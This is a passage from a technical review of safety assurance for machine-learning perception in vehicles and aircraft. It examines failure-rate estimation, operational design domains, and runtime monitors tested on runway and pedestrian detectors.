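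The estimates may be far too low. On a second set of points, the method gave a failure rate of 0.83% with an upper limit of 0.832%, although the classifier got 8% of the test points wrong. If the test points represent actual use, that 8% is a direct estimate of the failure rate. Dong and colleagues' formula for the limit uses the square root of the variance, but the published limit matches a calculation that uses the variance itself. Correcting this raises the limit to about 1.6%, still far below 8%.

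The likely cause is how the method treats cells that contain no labelled data. It takes the model's most common answer in such a cell as correct, so a cell in which the model is always wrong counts as perfect. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the model does very badly in some regions, and suggest paying people to label more data.

Photographs have far too many possible cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers and estimate frequencies from the compressed versions. They then test small regions around a random selection of the collected images and weight each region by its estimated frequency. This seems to count common images twice, because a collection that represents actual use already contains more of them. Weighting the first profile in the table twice would give an overall failure rate of 0.11% instead of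 0.38%.

### An underwater vehicle and a ground robot

The main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment. It has to recognise six kinds of object, such as a pipe and an oil barrel, and keep a safe distance from them. Dong and colleagues traced how a misclassification could bring the vehicle too close to an object, and built a fault tree, a diagram for calculating how component failures combine. Once engineers set an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle, they can work back through the tree to a limit for the classifier. Dong and colleagues suggest basing the acceptable risk on the performance of human divers, but warn that there may not be enough data on how divers perform.

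The estimated frequencies were fairly even in this study, so weighting by them made little difference. Training the model against adversarial perturbations lowered its estimated failure rate.

The second study used a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. The same kind of training lowered its model's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make the model less reliable overall. A test of local robustness alone would have missed the loss in precision. In both studies the estimates stabilised as more regions were tested, but a stable estimate can still be wrong if the assumptions behind it are wrong.

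The table lists the seven assumptions, with an example of how each could fail for a pedestrian detector.

| Assumption | How it could fail on the road |
|---|---|
| Inputs with different correct labels are at least a minimum distance apart | Thick fog makes images with and without a pedestrian identical |
| All inputs in a cell have the same correct label | Two nearly identical frames show someone just outside and just inside the one-metre limit at the crossing |
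| The collected data represent actual use | Developers collect as many night images as day images, although the car mostly drives by day |
| The model does better than random guessing in every cell | The detector misses nearly every child in dark clothing |
| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Real changes in light produce some pixel patterns far more often than others |
| The estimates of frequency and failure are independent | Both are poor for the same rare conditions |
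| Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of regions to test | The collection has so few images of low sun that its estimated frequency is a guess |

Dong and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify, but doubt that any equally rigorous method works under weaker assumptions. They also expect frequencies to be easier to estimate for cars, because companies have recorded millions of miles of test drives.

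The definition of λ also assumes that successive inputs are independent. A failure rate of 0.38% per image therefore isn't enough to calculate the chance of missing someone for a whole second, which also depends on how the misses cluster over time.

### Estimating frequencies from small logs

Rare conditions can account for most of the overall failure rate, but they have the least data. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which concerns groups of language models, therefore estimates a range for each frequency instead of a single value. One way is to add two imaginary inputs to the log and calculate a condition's frequency twice, first assuming that neither input shows the condition and then that both do. If one of 100 logged inputs shows low sun on a wet road, the range is 1/102 to 3/102, or about 1% to 2.9%. With rain still at 9%, the overall failure rate in the example is between 0.38%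 and 0.77%.

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) applies the weighting idea to broad driving conditions, which are easier to count than cells of pixels. It divides the ODD into situations, such as "rain, strong wind, night", and keeps a separate failure estimate for each. The component can run in "shadow mode", processing real camera images without influencing the car. Each success or failure updates the estimate for the situation in which it occurred. If the system is 70% sure that it is raining, 70% of the evidence goes to the rainy situations.

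Engineers can then look at each situation separately or combine them into one figure, weighting each by its frequency. The stated uncertainty stays high for situations with little data. Herd and colleagues compared this approach with a single pooled failure rate for a pedestrian detector, and report that the pooled rate hid both situations where the detector performed poorly and gaps in the data.

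One way to estimate how often a combination of conditions occurs is to multiply the probabilities of its parts, which assumes that the parts are independent. This assumption is often false for weather. If the road is wet 10% of the time and the sun is low 10% of the time, multiplication gives 1% for both together. The true figure could be anywhere from zero, if clouds always hide the sun when the road is wet, to 10%, if the road is wet only when the sun is low. In the invented example, the detector would be tolerable at one end of that range and bad at the other. A developer can avoid the problem by counting the important combinations directly, but this takes more data.

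### Can anyone list the conditions?

Frequencies are useful only for conditions that someone has listed. Writing about aviation, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, argue that engineers mostly use machine learning because they can't fully specify the operational design domain (ODD), whereas a model can learn from examples. If so, engineers who use machine learning would mostly be unable to meet a requirement for a complete ODD.

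This objection is strong against a complete description of what the camera may see, but weaker against a description of where the vehicle may go. Nobody can specify every way a pedestrian may look, but a carmaker can limit the car to daylight and 60 km/h. Dario and colleagues agree that engineers can specify position, speed and weather for the system as a whole. A safety case can also work with an incomplete list. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes the more modest task of identifying conditions in which perception works reliably and providing statistical evidence that it does.

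Engineers also disagree about whether an ODD should describe the world or the image. Drivers and regulators can understand a real-world limit such as "visibility of at least 100 metres", and a weather sensor can check it, but it doesn't cover a smear on the lens. Software can check every frame against limits on image brightness or contrast, but an image within those limits can still show a pedestrian whose coat matches the road. The ISO/IEC example of face detection combines both approaches, with a minimum face size in pixels and a maximum camera angle.

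Dario and colleagues describe an operational design domain (ODD) for software that finds the runway while an aircraft is landing. The ODD limits the aircraft's position, roll, pitch and yaw, and engineers can use these limits to calculate where the runway should appear in the image. When they checked a public dataset made for this task, only 64% of its 12,212 training images met the limits. A developer who defined the ODD from this dataset would therefore get a noticeably different one from a developer who used the written limits.

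### Deriving the conditions from data

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, let recorded data define the boundary. Each recorded state, such as a combination of altitude and speed, gives nearby states a score between 0 and 1 that falls with distance. The scores combine as follows:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …

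If two recorded states give a new state scores of 0.5 and 0.4, its combined score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.7. The new state is inside the ODD if its combined score reaches a threshold. Developers choose the threshold based on the share of valid states they are willing to exclude by mistake.

Christensen and colleagues tested a method for estimating an operational design domain (ODD) from recorded flights, using an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true ODD they knew. More than 99% of the test states that the method accepted were inside the ODD. But it accepted only 59% to 63% of the valid states for the vertical part of the system, and 46% to 66% for the horizontal part, depending on the threshold. The recorded flights did not cover large parts of the ODD.

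The method did much better than drawing the smallest convex shape around the data. In a test with a region removed from the vertical ODD, that shape wrongly accepted 55% of the states in the region, while the new method accepted 4%. The new method's rate fell to about 0.6% when the developers also supplied examples of states to exclude.

As Christensen and colleagues point out, the derived ODD reflects where data are plentiful, not where the system is safe. If a carmaker's recordings contain plenty of low sun but no snow, the ODD will include low sun even if the detector fails there 20% of the time, and exclude snow even if the detector works well in it. Someone also has to choose what to record. The aircraft data consist of a few measured quantities, and a method that uses only such quantities can't reveal that umbrellas matter if nobody recorded them.

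### Formal languages for ODDs

A formal language makes an ODD easier to check and share. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, note that existing standards mostly describe ODDs in ordinary prose, which test software can't readily use. They wrote the categories of one standard, ISO 34503, in Pkl, Apple's language for configuration files. Their template requires the writer to state whether traffic drives on the left or the right, and rejects a lane width outside 2.7 to 3.2 metres. The writer can change such limits, and would need to do so to include the 3.7-metre highway lane in the lane-centring study.

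The software can detect a missing or impossible value, but not a missing category. If the template has no entry for low sun on a wet road, an ODD that omits this condition passes every check. Skoglund and colleagues also mention that the language could store probabilities, but someone would still have to measure them.

ODDs differ in how they treat unlisted conditions. A restrictive ODD, the type Skoglund and colleagues use, includes only the conditions its writer lists, while a permissive one includes everything its writer doesn't exclude. Suppose neither list mentions wildfire smoke. Under the restrictive ODD, the car must not drive itself in smoke, while under the permissive one, the developer has promised that it can. The restrictive ODD is safer in principle, but it protects people only if the car recognises when a condition is not on the list.

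### Monitors that check conditions during use

Dario and colleagues divide the software that makes this check into three types. An ODD monitor compares sensor readings with the written limits. An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether an image differs from the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks the model's internals or output for signs that the answer is probably wrong.

They tested one of each on 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways that the detector had not seen in training. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. The last column is calculated from their results.

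| Monitor | Errors caught (share of all images) | Correct results rejected (share of all images) | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors. But they rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The error rate fell only from 20.2% on all images to 17.7% on the images they accepted.

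The ODD monitor is meant to enforce the limits, so it should reject an image from outside them even if the detector gets it right. It also couldn't check the weather, because the images came without weather data. But the detector was wrong on about 22% of the images outside the position and angle limits and 20% of those inside, so those limits were a poor guide to where this detector works. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good results to be used in safety-critical systems.

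The monitors for cars would also have to recognise many more conditions. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, asked general-purpose models that process images and text to identify 232 ODD elements, such as road markings, hail and damaged signs. The best models found 73% of them. Ünal and colleagues consider this too low for use in a moving car, but adequate for tasks such as checking a route in advance, where people can correct mistakes.

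Newer models have replaced the ones tested and may do better. But the test images were easier than much of real driving, because most showed daytime scenes and each showed its element clearly. A monitor that reports too many problems is dangerous too, since an unnecessary emergency stop in dense traffic can cause a crash.

### Perturbation tests and unlisted conditions

General perturbation tests can reveal weaknesses that testing a list of operating conditions misses. Dario and colleagues also added noise, blur, fog and brightness changes to the runway images. The faintest noise raised the share of images with errors from 20.2% to 31.9%, and the strongest raised it to 81.6%. The ODD monitor could not have detected these changes, because the aircraft's recorded position and angles stayed the same.

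The same tests revealed weaknesses in the monitors. The out-of-distribution monitor, which measures simple properties such as brightness and the number of edges, rejected nearly every image with the faintest noise, including almost all the images the detector got right. On images with a medium frosted-glass blur, it caught only about a sixth of the detector's errors.

Passing tests on listed conditions doesn't limit the risk from unlisted ones. Suppose a detector fails on 0.38% of inputs from listed conditions, and 0.5% of all inputs come from unlisted conditions. Its total failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.38%, if it never fails in the unlisted conditions, to about 0.88%, if it always does. A good result with added noise doesn't narrow this range, because it doesn't measure how often the detector fails on, say, a person lying in the road.

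Skoglund and colleagues describe the usual practice of leaving increasingly improbable situations off the list of operating conditions once the remaining risk is low enough. To justify this, a developer could estimate how often unlisted conditions occur. If people examine 3,000 independent, randomly chosen moments from real drives and find that all of them fit the list, the unlisted share is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Unlisted conditions then add at most 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate, even if the detector always fails in them.

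This works only if future drives resemble the recorded ones and the people checking the recordings notice what is unusual. Even then, 0.1% is a weak limit. The lane-centring study required fewer than one dangerous departure in 100 million hours, and showing that a system meets that limit would take an enormous random sample of ordinary driving.
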